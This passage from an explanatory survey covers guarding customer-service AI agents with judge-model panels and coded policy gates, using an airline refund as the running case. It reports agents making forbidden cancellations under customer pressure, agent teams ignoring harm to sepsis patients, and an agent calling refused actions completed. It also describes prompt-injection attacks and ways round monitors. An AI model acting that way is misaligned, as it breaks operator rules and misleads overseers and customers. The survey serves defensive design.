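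An operator can also use the votes to decide which cases a human should see. In Kohli's test, the panel was right 90.9 percent of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63.1 percent of the time when any judge dissented. *Who judges the judges?* points out that combining the votes into one score often discards this information. Tieman and Markou's diverse panels left more cases unanswered when four of the five models had to agree, and an operator could pass those cases to an employee. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) suggests using expensive extra automated checks where a single vote could change the result.

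Comparing models' answers doesn't reveal errors that the models share. In one set of tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate checker's mistakes. In another, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. An employee who reviews only the refunds that the models disagree on would never see these shared errors.

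*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It gives each decision a risk score that depends partly on whether small changes to the item change the judges' votes. The score identified some errors even where the judges strongly agreed. The airline could also have an employee check a random sample of unanimous approvals to estimate how often they are wrong.

### Requirements that code cannot check

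The best reason to use judges is that a policy gate cannot check some requirements, such as whether an explanation of the baggage rules is correct. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, uses a model to judge whether the agent gave the required disclosures and avoided unsupported promises about the outcome. *interwhen* (2026) gives "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an example of a guideline that is hard to code. In tests of the *NOMOS* gate, a judge with the full policy flagged 14 database changes that the coded rules had allowed. One problem it identified was a cancellation for a reason that the customer's insurance did not cover.

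*PolicyGuard* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for the airline's agent. It adds a checker that reads the conversation to verify whether the agent has followed the policy. About two thirds of the requirements in the simulated airline are procedural, such as getting consent or reading a record before changing it. Across three models, the checker raised the share of tasks completed successfully in all four attempts (pass^4) by 6 to 12 percentage points.

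The checker used the same model as the agent, which seems to conflict with Li and Hai's finding that repeated runs of one model add almost nothing. A second run can help if it has a narrower task, which probably explains the difference. The agent has to serve the customer, look up records and remember the rules, while the checker only has to compare the conversation with the policy.

Attackers can defeat a model-based filter by studying it and adapting their text to it, so a judge model should not be the only safeguard against dishonest refund claims.

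### When agents review each other's work

Some operators split a job among several agents and may expect them to catch one another's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that ran on the same model. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and a limit on the average cost per patient, but no program could meet both, so the agents had to choose between them.

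Programs built by teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with two other recent models. With two weaker models, the difference was 5 points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap was smaller and the behaviours explained less of it.

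Peer review between agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and give every agent a written safety specification. All the agents were Claude models, and the teams divided up work instead of voting, so the results don't measure how well a panel of judges performs. But they suggest that an airline with separate agents for bookings, baggage and refunds should assign the checking to a specific judge rather than assume that one agent will notice another's error.

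### What a check costs and what it cannot guarantee

A check by a model costs very little compared with a wrong refund. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimates about 1.4 cents for a judge that reads 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and writes 400, so three judges would add about 4 cents to each cancellation. *Our Own Jev* (2026) reports about 0.6 cents per session for a leading model that judged several sessions at once. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the price of 1,000 judgments ranged from about 1 cent to 4.11 dollars. But the cheap judges tended to be wrong in the same places as the expensive ones, which limits how much they can improve a panel.

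When a customer is waiting, delay may matter more than price. Calls to a judge took about one to three seconds in *MCAIR* (2026). The amount of text grew more than fourfold when the judge read the agent's full record instead of only its final answer. Judges can work at the same time, so a panel takes about as long as its slowest member. A small model on the operator's own hardware can be much faster, and typically took 0.18 seconds in *Our Own Jev*.

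Letting ordinary code settle the clear cases also saves time. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), coded checks took a few milliseconds and only 3.1 percent of decisions about actions went to a judge, which cut the average delay per task from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. To choose judges and set a threshold, an operator also needs to collect past cases and establish the right answers, which is probably a bigger burden than the delay.

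Even with that work done, a vote can't guarantee that the verdict in an individual case is correct. Gorbett and colleagues prove that when two models judge claims, their verdicts alone can't rule out that every claim they both accept is false. Past cases help only with estimating average accuracy. An airline might know that 91 percent of its panel's unanimous approvals have been correct, but it can't tell from the votes alone whether the panel was right to approve the 400-dollar refund now awaiting payment.

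## How fixed rules in code stop forbidden actions

A policy gate can check the 400-dollar refund against the airline's cancellation rules before it is paid, so the refund does not need a vote. The gate can read the relevant facts from the airline's database, which shows when the customer booked, in which cabin and with what insurance, and whether the flight is still operating.

### One cancellation request

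The model requests a cancellation by producing structured text with the name of the tool and the reservation number. The operator's software would run the tool immediately if there were no gate, but here it first passes the call to the gate. The gate looks up the reservation and denies the call because none of the four conditions for cancelling holds. The tool never runs, so the customer keeps the seat, and the model receives the reason for the denial instead of the tool's result.

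*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a conversation in which a simulated customer asked to cancel a reservation that met none of the four conditions for cancellation. The agent agreed and requested the cancellation. The gate blocked the request and returned the rule it violated. The agent then explained to the customer why each condition didn't apply, which it should have done at the start.

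Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of three inputs:

g(tool, arguments, database) → allow or reject

The function reads the database but never changes it. It doesn't call a model, so the same inputs always give the same answer, however persuasive the customer was. In one benchmark task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, while agents without gates did so in at most 1 of 16.

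Some rules also depend on earlier events, such as requiring the agent to read a reservation and get the customer's agreement before changing it. The gate in *LEANGUARD* therefore keeps its own history. A customer's confirmation counts for one exact action and only once, so agreeing to cancel one booking cannot authorise cancelling another. The gate also records each approved call before the tool runs. This record keeps the agent from sending a refund twice if the payment system stops responding halfway through and it is not yet known whether the money has left.

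### The decision formula

*LEANGUARD* sorts rules into permits, requirements and prohibitions. A permit marks an action as one the agent may take at all. A requirement must hold whenever it applies, and a prohibition blocks the action outright. Let c stand for everything the gate considers: the proposed call, the facts from the database and the history. Let P, R and F be the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to the call. The gate allows the call exactly when all four of these conditions hold:

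- p(c) is true for at least one permit p in P
- r(c) is true for every requirement r in R
- f(c) is false for every prohibition f in F
- no rule produced an error

In the 400-dollar refund case, a permit covers the cancellation tool, and the call meets three requirements: the reservation belongs to the customer, the agent has read it, and the customer has confirmed the cancellation. But the ticket isn't eligible for cancellation, so the code denies the call. A call must meet every requirement, and no permit can override a failed one.

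The coded airline policy contains no prohibitions, because a rule of the form "cancel only if" works as a requirement. In other applications, the same gate uses prohibitions to block operations that should never run, such as exporting passwords or erasing audit logs.

The condition about errors matters when data is missing. Suppose the airline adds a rule against cancelling a trip that the passenger has partly flown, and the database has no status for the flight. A badly written program might treat the missing status as "not flown" and allow the cancellation. Under the formula, the missing status counts as an error, so the gate denies the call.

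### What the guarantee assumes

The rules in *LEANGUARD* are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved that for every policy and every context, the gate allows a call only if the formula holds. Under three assumptions that the proof does not establish, the agent therefore cannot carry out an action the rules forbid.

One is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the gate. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a gate at the point where software dispatches tool calls checks only the actions an agent declares. If the airline's agent could also run scripts, a script labelled as a report could contact the booking system directly and bypass a gate on the cancellation tool. *Kairos* instead puts its monitor on the host machine, where all input and output must pass through it. Such a monitor often cannot determine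 whether an action is authorised, so if it could only allow or block actions, it would sometimes refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. The monitor in *Kairos* can therefore also hold an action back and release it later. The airline's agent needs only a short list of tools and no scripts, so a gate on tool calls suits it better, provided that only the gate holds the credentials for the booking system.

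The facts must also be accurate. If the database records a flight cancellation an hour late, the gate will refuse a refund to a passenger who is entitled to one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* measured the effect of bad data in a separate test of agents on multi-step projects. With accurate records, agents behind a gate completed 98 percent of the projects without a mistake. When the researchers corrupted the gate's records, that share fell to 72 percent with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, and to 6 percent with an average of 6.5.

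Finally, the rules must express what the airline wants, because the gate enforces mistaken rules just as reliably. For example, upgrading a ticket in order to cancel it may satisfy every coded rule, even if the airline meant to forbid it.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that a gate replaces an unstable question about attackers with an engineering one: "is the policy right, is the code right". In the paper's tests, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against one small model and 12 of 156 against a somewhat larger one behind the same gate. All 14 successes came from a single task, in which the attack falsified content without breaking any rule. The rules alone determined which attacks could succeed, while the success rate depended on how readily the model followed the planted text.

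Even when all three assumptions hold, a gate can refuse actions but cannot make the agent perform one, such as sending a compensation certificate that the airline owes. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model write a plan before it acts. A verification program then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules, including rules about steps that must come later. The system still checks each call as it happens, because the model may depart from its plan.

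### An idea from the 1970s

The policy gate descends from the reference monitor, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, most with unrestricted access to memory, and nobody could check that much code for flaws. Anderson suggested putting the security decisions in one small mechanism that checks every access a program attempts against its user's permissions.

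Anderson required this mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test. The same requirements suit a policy gate, where the language model is the program that nobody can fully check. The airline rules in *LEANGUARD* take up 288 lines of code, so a careful reader can read them in an afternoon, unlike a model with billions of parameters.

In a 1975 paper excerpted in *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder call for complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. They warn against saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Under the airline's 24-hour rule, for example, if the gate finds a booking eligible 23 hours after purchase and reuses that answer two hours later, it will allow a cancellation that the rules forbid.

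### When the gate cannot decide

Sometimes a gate cannot complete its check because the database does not respond, a field is empty, or the gate's code has a bug. A fail-closed gate then denies the call, while a fail-open gate allows it.

The gates that Reddy and colleagues built fail open. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and runs the call anyway, so that bugs in the gate do not block legitimate requests. This is reasonable for an experiment on whether gates help agents complete tasks, but it is a poor choice for refunds, because an attacker who finds an input that crashes the gate can use it to bypass the gate.

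*LEANGUARD* fails closed, meaning that it blocks any action it cannot check, so it may also block permitted actions. On customer-service tasks, it stopped 72 calls because of faults in the code that connects the gate to the booking and order systems. In a test with other applications, it refused 2,728 general shell commands because their effects could not be determined, and 835 share orders because they had no stated price.

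Designers also choose a default for actions that no rule covers. *LEANGUARD* denies any call without a permit, while the gates of Reddy and colleagues allow any call that no gate rejects. Saltzer and Schroeder favour denial because omissions from the rules are easier to notice. If somebody forgets to list an allowed action, a legitimate request fails and a user soon complains, whereas under the opposite default, a forbidden action missing from the list succeeds, and in normal use nobody may notice.

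When in doubt, it makes sense for the airline to deny the cancellation and send the case to an employee. This probably does little harm during a database failure, because the cancellation could not have gone through anyway.

### Results on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the 50 simulated airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. The agent used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model, and tried each task five times. Without gates, 78 percent of its failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. An operator who looked only for error messages would have missed them.

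The researchers then added four gates. One checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, and another whether a baggage change followed the allowance. The other two blocked changes to the number of passengers and changes to records that the agent had not read. Success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. When the researchers repeated the test with 15 new attempts per task, the gain was almost the same, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts more than tripled, from 8 to 26 percent.

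The gates differed greatly in quality. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution included the refused call.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. Its 161 correct refusals support this, but another of their tests supports it only weakly. When they removed the cancellation gate from a set of five, success fell by 2 percentage points, although the four gates together had raised it by 12. Removing any other gate raised success by 3 to 6 points, and changes of 2 to 6 points could be due to chance.

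The baggage gate was ordinary code that always gave the same answer to the same input, yet 40 of its 42 refusals were wrong. An airline should therefore run a new gate on past conversations and have someone read what it would have refused.

Gates add little where the tools already enforce the rules. In the benchmark's retail domain, a forbidden cancellation causes an error and changes nothing. Adding a set of retail gates reduced successes from 40 of 64 attempts to 37, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. On a separate benchmark of tool use, a gate never refused a call in 200 tasks. An airline whose booking system already rejects ineligible cancellations doesn't need a gate for the same rule.

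With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the four gates raised success from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. On three tasks where gates refused calls, the agent did worse than without them. In all of these experiments, the researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had in view when writing them. Even when they repeated an experiment, they changed only the random seeds and kept the same tasks.

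*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* provides an independent test on the airline tasks, with a different gate and two other models. Together, the two studies suggest that the benefit depends on how often the agent tries to break the rules:

| Agent's model | Conversations with a refusal | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 29.6% | 42.0% |
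| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5% | 73.0% | 75.5% |

The gain in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, but this agent made seven forbidden changes in 200 conversations without the gate and none with it. An operator who cares about wrong refunds may want the gate even if it barely improves overall success.

The same study compared refusing a call with gentler measures. Over 100 conversations, the Qwen3-235B agent made 26 forbidden changes without any of these measures. When the software showed it which rules applied to each reservation, it made 4. When the software returned a warning but accepted the same call on a second try, it made 8, six of them ineligible cancellations. Simulated customers typically pressed the agent until it gave in, and it called one cancellation a "goodwill gesture". With a gate that always refused,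 the agent made no forbidden changes. Success rates under the three measures were too close to tell apart, at 49 to 54 percent, so strict refusal did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks completed compared with the gentler measures.

More recent models also break the rules. He and colleagues counted 11 violations by Claude Opus 4.6 on the 50 airline tasks, and between 25 and 29 by each of three cheaper models. With their full system, none of the four models committed a violation. To isolate the effect of the gate, they added it to two agents that already followed verified plans. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 50 to 60 percent with GPT-5.4 mini and from 38 to 62 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini agent completed 62 percent of the tasks with or without the gate, but without it the agent broke a rule in many of them.

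The researchers counted violations with the same rules that the gate enforces, so the count must be zero if the software works. The number of violations without a gate and the change in task success are more informative.

A gate adds very little delay because it makes no model calls. Its main drawbacks for the airline are likely to be wrong refusals and what the agent does after a refusal. On one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent of Reddy and colleagues, which failed all five attempts. In the project test of *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, one model described 70 of 86 refused actions as completed, because it learned of each refusal only on the next turn. When it was notified immediately, it made no such false claims in 89 refusals. An airline's agent that announces a refund the gate has just blocked would repeat Air Canada's problem.

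### Forbidden calls and planted instructions

*LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models of different sizes on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench*. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number may be higher because the researchers could not check consent afterwards. With the gate, no forbidden call ran.

Task success fell from 72.7 percent without the gate to 68.9 percent when the gate reported only that a call had not run. When the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9 percent, which is not clearly different from the result without the gate. The hints reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 because the agents repeated the same mistake less often. The loss in success came from the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, success was 68.8 percent without the gate and 71.2 percent with the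 gate and its hints.

The researchers also used DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to make agents do harm. The attackers either put their instructions in the request to the agent (a direct attack) or plant them in something else the agent reads (an indirect attack). The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent and of indirect attacks from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

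This happened because the researchers ran the gate in a read-only setting. Agents could read the customer's own records and public data, but they had no permission to change anything. About half of the lost tasks were medical ones, in which the gate refused to register the patient. The results for separate applications are more useful to an operator:

| Application | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with gate | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with gate |
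|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0% | 64.3% → 0% |

Switching the agent off would have achieved the same two results in travel, the application closest to the airline. Telecom is better evidence because the gate stopped nearly all direct attacks without reducing useful work, although the legitimate tasks there rarely required changing a record.

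An airline's agent needs permission to cancel bookings, which an attacker can try to misuse. Neither benchmark tests this properly. Agents in *τ²-Bench* may make changes and some customers lie to them, but nobody plants instructions. Attackers do plant instructions in DTap, but the agents there could not make changes. The drop to 5.9 percent therefore doesn't predict how well a gate would protect an agent that issues refunds. The airline can rely on the narrower guarantee that a planted instruction cannot cause a cancellation that the coded rules forbid.

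The 289 attacks that got past the gate did harm through what the agent said, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for card details under a false pretext. In all of them, the gate allowed no call that changed a record, and in 158 it allowed no call at all. In travel, the gate stopped every direct attack, but 9.7 percent of indirect attacks still succeeded in this way. A gate on tool calls cannot stop these attacks, so the airline also needs a check on what the agent tells customers.

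### What the flagged conversations reveal

The coded rules cover only the part of a written policy that a gate can enforce on tool calls. To look for violations of the rest, *LEANGUARD* had a language model read the *τ²-Bench* conversations and flag any in which a completed call broke the written policy. The model flagged 9.7 percent of conversations without the gate, 5.6 percent with the gate, and 6.5 percent with the gate and its hints.

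It would be tempting to conclude that the agents still broke uncoded rules in 5.6 percent of conversations. The gate had allowed every call in them, so either the written policy contained a requirement that the code lacked, or the gate had incorrect facts, or the judge was wrong. The researchers sorted the 182 flagged calls from both versions of the gate by reason:

| Reason for the flag | Calls |
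|---|---|
| The gate had a record of consent, but the judge disagreed | 71 |
| The gate used facts that the judge could not see | 37 |
| No coded rule: handing the customer to a human | 23 |
| No coded rule: order in which the agent handled requests | 23 |
| No coded rule: consent to an action for which the gate requires none | 18 |
| Other calls, including some that only read data | 10 |

About 59 percent of the flagged calls (108 of 182) concern rules that the gate enforces. In some of these, the judge was clearly wrong. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming even though the system's records showed that the customer was abroad. The 71 disputes over consent are harder to settle. In these tests, another model simulated the screen where customers confirm an action, and it sometimes recorded an agreement that the customer had not given, so the gate applied its rule correctly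 to a false record.

The remaining 64 calls are in the three categories without a coded rule, and not all of them are violations. For instance, the written policy does not regulate the order in which an agent handles a customer's requests. The flags about transferring customers to a human are more useful, because the policy restricts those transfers and an operator could consider coding that restriction.

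The flags therefore help locate missing rules, but they are a poor estimate of how many violations remain. The judge can miss violations or flag ones that did not happen, and it was the same model as one of the agents it judged. To estimate the true rate, the airline would need people to read a random sample of conversations, including those the judge did not flag.

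## Where the rules come from and what they cannot express

A gate enforces only the rules in its code, so an engineer or a language model first has to translate the airline's written policy into code. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model translated 607 written policies for about 3 cents each, compared with roughly 11 dollars each for an engineer's time. All 607 translations compiled as valid code, but valid code can still forbid the wrong thing, so most of the effort goes into finding mistakes in the drafts.

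### How a policy becomes code

In *NOMOS*, software splits the policy into clauses. A model then drafts rules for each clause, using only a closed list of conditions that a person has prepared and a closed list of the agent's tools. For example, it turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights whenever the ticket is basic economy. The model drafts the rules five times. Ordinary code repairs or rejects defective drafts, and a rule survives only if most runs produced it. Each surviving rule is stored with the policy sentence it came from, so a reviewer can compare the two.

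The code found structural defects in 37 percent of the 79 airline drafts and 13 percent of the 53 retail drafts. One retail draft blocked every tool, including the two needed to identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so the agent could never have used any of them. An airline draft would have required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. When the researchers switched off all these checks, they got 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work.

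Other rules are well formed but wrong. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, the only time such a request makes sense. The researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations through the gate, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

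But the replay missed an error in the airline rules. The policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but allows the passenger to move to another cabin on the same flight. One tool makes both changes, so the drafted rule blocked both. The replay flagged only rules that refused at least 90 percent of the calls to a tool, and this rule refused a smaller share. A comparison with 16 hand-written rules also missed the error, because they contained the same mistake. The hand-written rules also refused all 228 calls that the drafted rules refused in a replay. Agreement between sets of rules, like agreement among a panel of judges, is weak evidence that they are correct when they share an error.

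So a person still needs to read the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking that every requirement has at least one rule, and that every rule follows from the text it is meant to encode. Missing rules are easy to overlook because they produce no error message. In the retail tests of *NOMOS*, the drafted rules left out two policy clauses, one on where refunds go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Violations of those clauses made up 21 of the 40 that got past the gate. *interwhen* adds a mathematical proof that the code matches a formal specification, but a model also writes that specification, and the proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy.

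Even with these errors, the drafted rules were useful. An airline agent broke at least one of the hand-written rules in 66.3 percent of its database changes without the gate and 2.6 percent with it. The 66.3 percent falls to 36.8 percent if one "yes" from the customer may cover several announced changes. With the gate, the agent made only a third as many changes but completed 47.6 percent of its tasks, up from 39.2 percent. That gain could be due to chance, but the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose more clearly, from 23 to 37 percent.

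### Other ways to check the rules

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes using a model to translate an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A deterministic checker looked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second model compared the draft's meaning with the policy's. Other researchers had hand-coded only 23 of the rules. The new rules, including some taken from the existing tool code, blocked 94 to 100 percent of the recorded runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

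That result is hard to interpret because it includes ordinary tasks with no attacker. Either the agents broke the policy almost every time they changed a record, or the rules would have stopped nearly all useful work. The researchers did not measure how many of the blocked changes were legitimate.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and past attacks. The solver then looks for a counterexample to each safety requirement:

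∃ r, v: D(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r describes the situation, v is the decision to allow or deny, D(r) means that the description is possible, P(r, v) means that the policy gives decision v for r, and A(r, v) means that the safety requirement holds. If the solver finds such a pair, the policy has a gap and the model revises it. If no pair exists, the policy meets the requirement in every situation that the descriptions can express. An administrator then reviews the rules before deployment.

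At run time, a model still fills in parts of the description, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. Ordinary code then decides whether to allow the call. If the model labels an attacker's address as coming from the user, the rules can allow a call that should be forbidden, even though the solver's proof still holds.

The rules also depended heavily on the tasks used to develop them. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent learns more, they reduced the success rate of attacks on one model from 8.6 to 0.7 percent. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 76.7 to 60.0 percent. With rules developed on a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 percent of the tasks. An airline that adds a new tool or service should therefore expect many wrong refusals until it revises the rules.

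*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses the different problem of whether to install a tool that someone else wrote. Its hand-written rules use evidence from the tool's description, its behaviour in trial runs and its source code. One example rule denies any tool that can both run system commands and reach the network. In a test with eight malicious and eight harmless tools, the rules rejected six malicious ones using descriptions and trial runs. With the source code as well, they rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones. A language model given the same facts made as many errors as the rules in both cases, so the advantage of rules here was that people can repeat and audit the decision.

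| System | Check before deployment | Model in the run-time decision | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | Structural checks and replay of past conversations | No | Airline tasks completed: 39.2% → 47.6%, with some wrong refusals |
| Mondl and colleagues | Deterministic checker and a second model | No | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solver and an administrator | Yes, to label the situation | AgentDyn tasks completed: 76.7% → 60.0% |
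| Ravindran and Deochake | Evidence about each tool, judged by hand-written rules | No, in the rule-based version | 2 of 8 harmless tools rejected, the other 6 restricted |

### Rules about where data came from

Some harmful tool calls look harmless on their own. Suppose an employee asks an office agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary, but the document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. Sending email to suppliers may be routine, so the tool and the recipient aren't enough to determine whether the call is safe. The gate must also check what influenced the message.

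FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, records this in an event graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. In this example, arrows lead to the email from both the supplier's document and a confidential file that the agent opened afterwards. Three rules then decide the case:

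- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- The gate denies an action that sends data outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules apply repeatedly along the arrows, so they work however many steps separate the document from the email. If the agent had not opened the confidential file, the gate would have allowed the email.

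The guarantee requires complete mediation and an accurate graph. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a model used, so FORGE assumes that each of the model's messages depends on everything in its history. This is the safe assumption, because a dependency missing from the graph could hide an attack, but it also causes unnecessary refusals.

The researchers measured this cost on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. When the only protection was a repeated reminder of the user's request, 14.1 percent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 83.7 percent of tasks when there was no attack. A strict policy that forbade consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text cut successful attacks to 0.6 percent, but it also cut completed tasks to 33.2 percent. Under a narrower policy that checked whether the user had asked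 for the action and where its target came from, 0.9 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5 percent of tasks.

*NOMOS* helps explain why the cost varies so much. The researchers wrote a policy for each of AgentDojo's four task groups that mainly limits the agent to targets the user has named. The banking policy also lets the agent pay recipients in the account's history.

| Tasks | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with gate |
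|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (team chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In the team chat, users often ask the agent to open a link that a colleague posted or to message someone mentioned in a channel. An attack has the same form, so the rule blocks both. In banking, the user has usually named the recipient or paid them before. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment that the attacker had ordered, to someone already in the history, and the zero in that row does not include these runs.

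A rule of this kind should interfere little with the airline's refunds. Refunds go back to the original payment method, which the gate can read from the booking, so no legitimate refund depends on a destination that the agent found in a message. The rule would block much more of the legitimate work of an office agent whose job is to act on incoming mail.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, changes the agent itself. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program before seeing any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. Planted text therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

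Injected text can still change a value, for instance by making the second model extract the attacker's address instead of a colleague's. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before a tool runs, a policy written in code checks these tags and can block a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ widely. According to *NOMOS*, CaMeL's developers reported that it lowered completion by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, and from 84 to 77 percent in the main configuration. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction "comparatively modest". But when Zhang and colleagues retested CaMeL with four other models, it completed only 18 to 31 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 65 to 88 percent without a defence, and none of the AgentDyn tasks. They had adapted CaMeL to their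 own test software, which may explain part of the difference.

The result on AgentDyn is plausible, though, because its tasks often require the agent to learn what to do from outside material. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that designs of this type cannot do a task if the necessary steps appear only in untrusted data, as in "Follow the instructions in the supplier's email."

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. The model makes its plan from that request, even when a customer is asking for an improper refund, so the airline would still need its cancellation rules.

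### Rules that code cannot decide

A gate can easily enforce the rule "Never cancel a flown ticket", because the booking database shows whether the passenger has flown any part of the trip. "Do not give misleading advice" is harder to enforce because no database field records whether an answer is misleading, and the same true sentence may mislead one customer and help another, depending on what they asked.

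*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) calls a condition decidable if a fixed procedure can get the exact answer from stated facts without interpretation. Other conditions need judgment, even if the answer is obvious to any person. A single rule can contain both kinds. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can count the days but cannot decide whether a conflict is material. The airline's gate can look up whether a customer has insurance, but deciding whether "my mother isn't well" counts as a covered reason takes judgment.

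Code can check many of the rules for business agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that code could enforce 74 percent of the requirements in three benchmarks, including the one with the simulated airline, and that simple checks were enough for 95 percent of those. But one of the three, a medical benchmark, had no safety policy, so the researchers supplied the 88 rules that Mondl and colleagues later translated. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85 percent stated no verifiable requirements. A company whose policy consists mainly of phrases such as "be fair to the customer" could enforce much less of it with code.

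Letting a model decide which rules to code is risky. Rhodes asked four models to classify conditions as decidable or not. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on the rules of a deployed agent they wrongly called 29 to 71 percent of the judgment conditions decidable, depending on the model. These percentages are rough, since there were only 24 such conditions and a model had assigned the reference labels. The direction of the error matters more than the exact percentages, because once a judgment rule has become a simple check, the system never sends the case to a judge or a person and records that the agent complied.

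To catch such errors, Rhodes proposes testing the code. The code should read only data that the agent cannot write, its answer should change when that data changes, and rewording the record should not affect the answer. Suppose a model turns "explain the fee clearly" into a check that a field called "fee explained" is set to yes. If the agent fills in that field, the check fails the first test.

A single rule can also combine code with a model's judgment. In *Sapien* (2026), a rule can use a model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, while ordinary code fixes which document the agent may read and who may receive the email. The model's answer can only add a restriction, so even if planted text causes the model to wrongly answer yes, the email still goes only to the permitted recipient.

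### Products that only produce text

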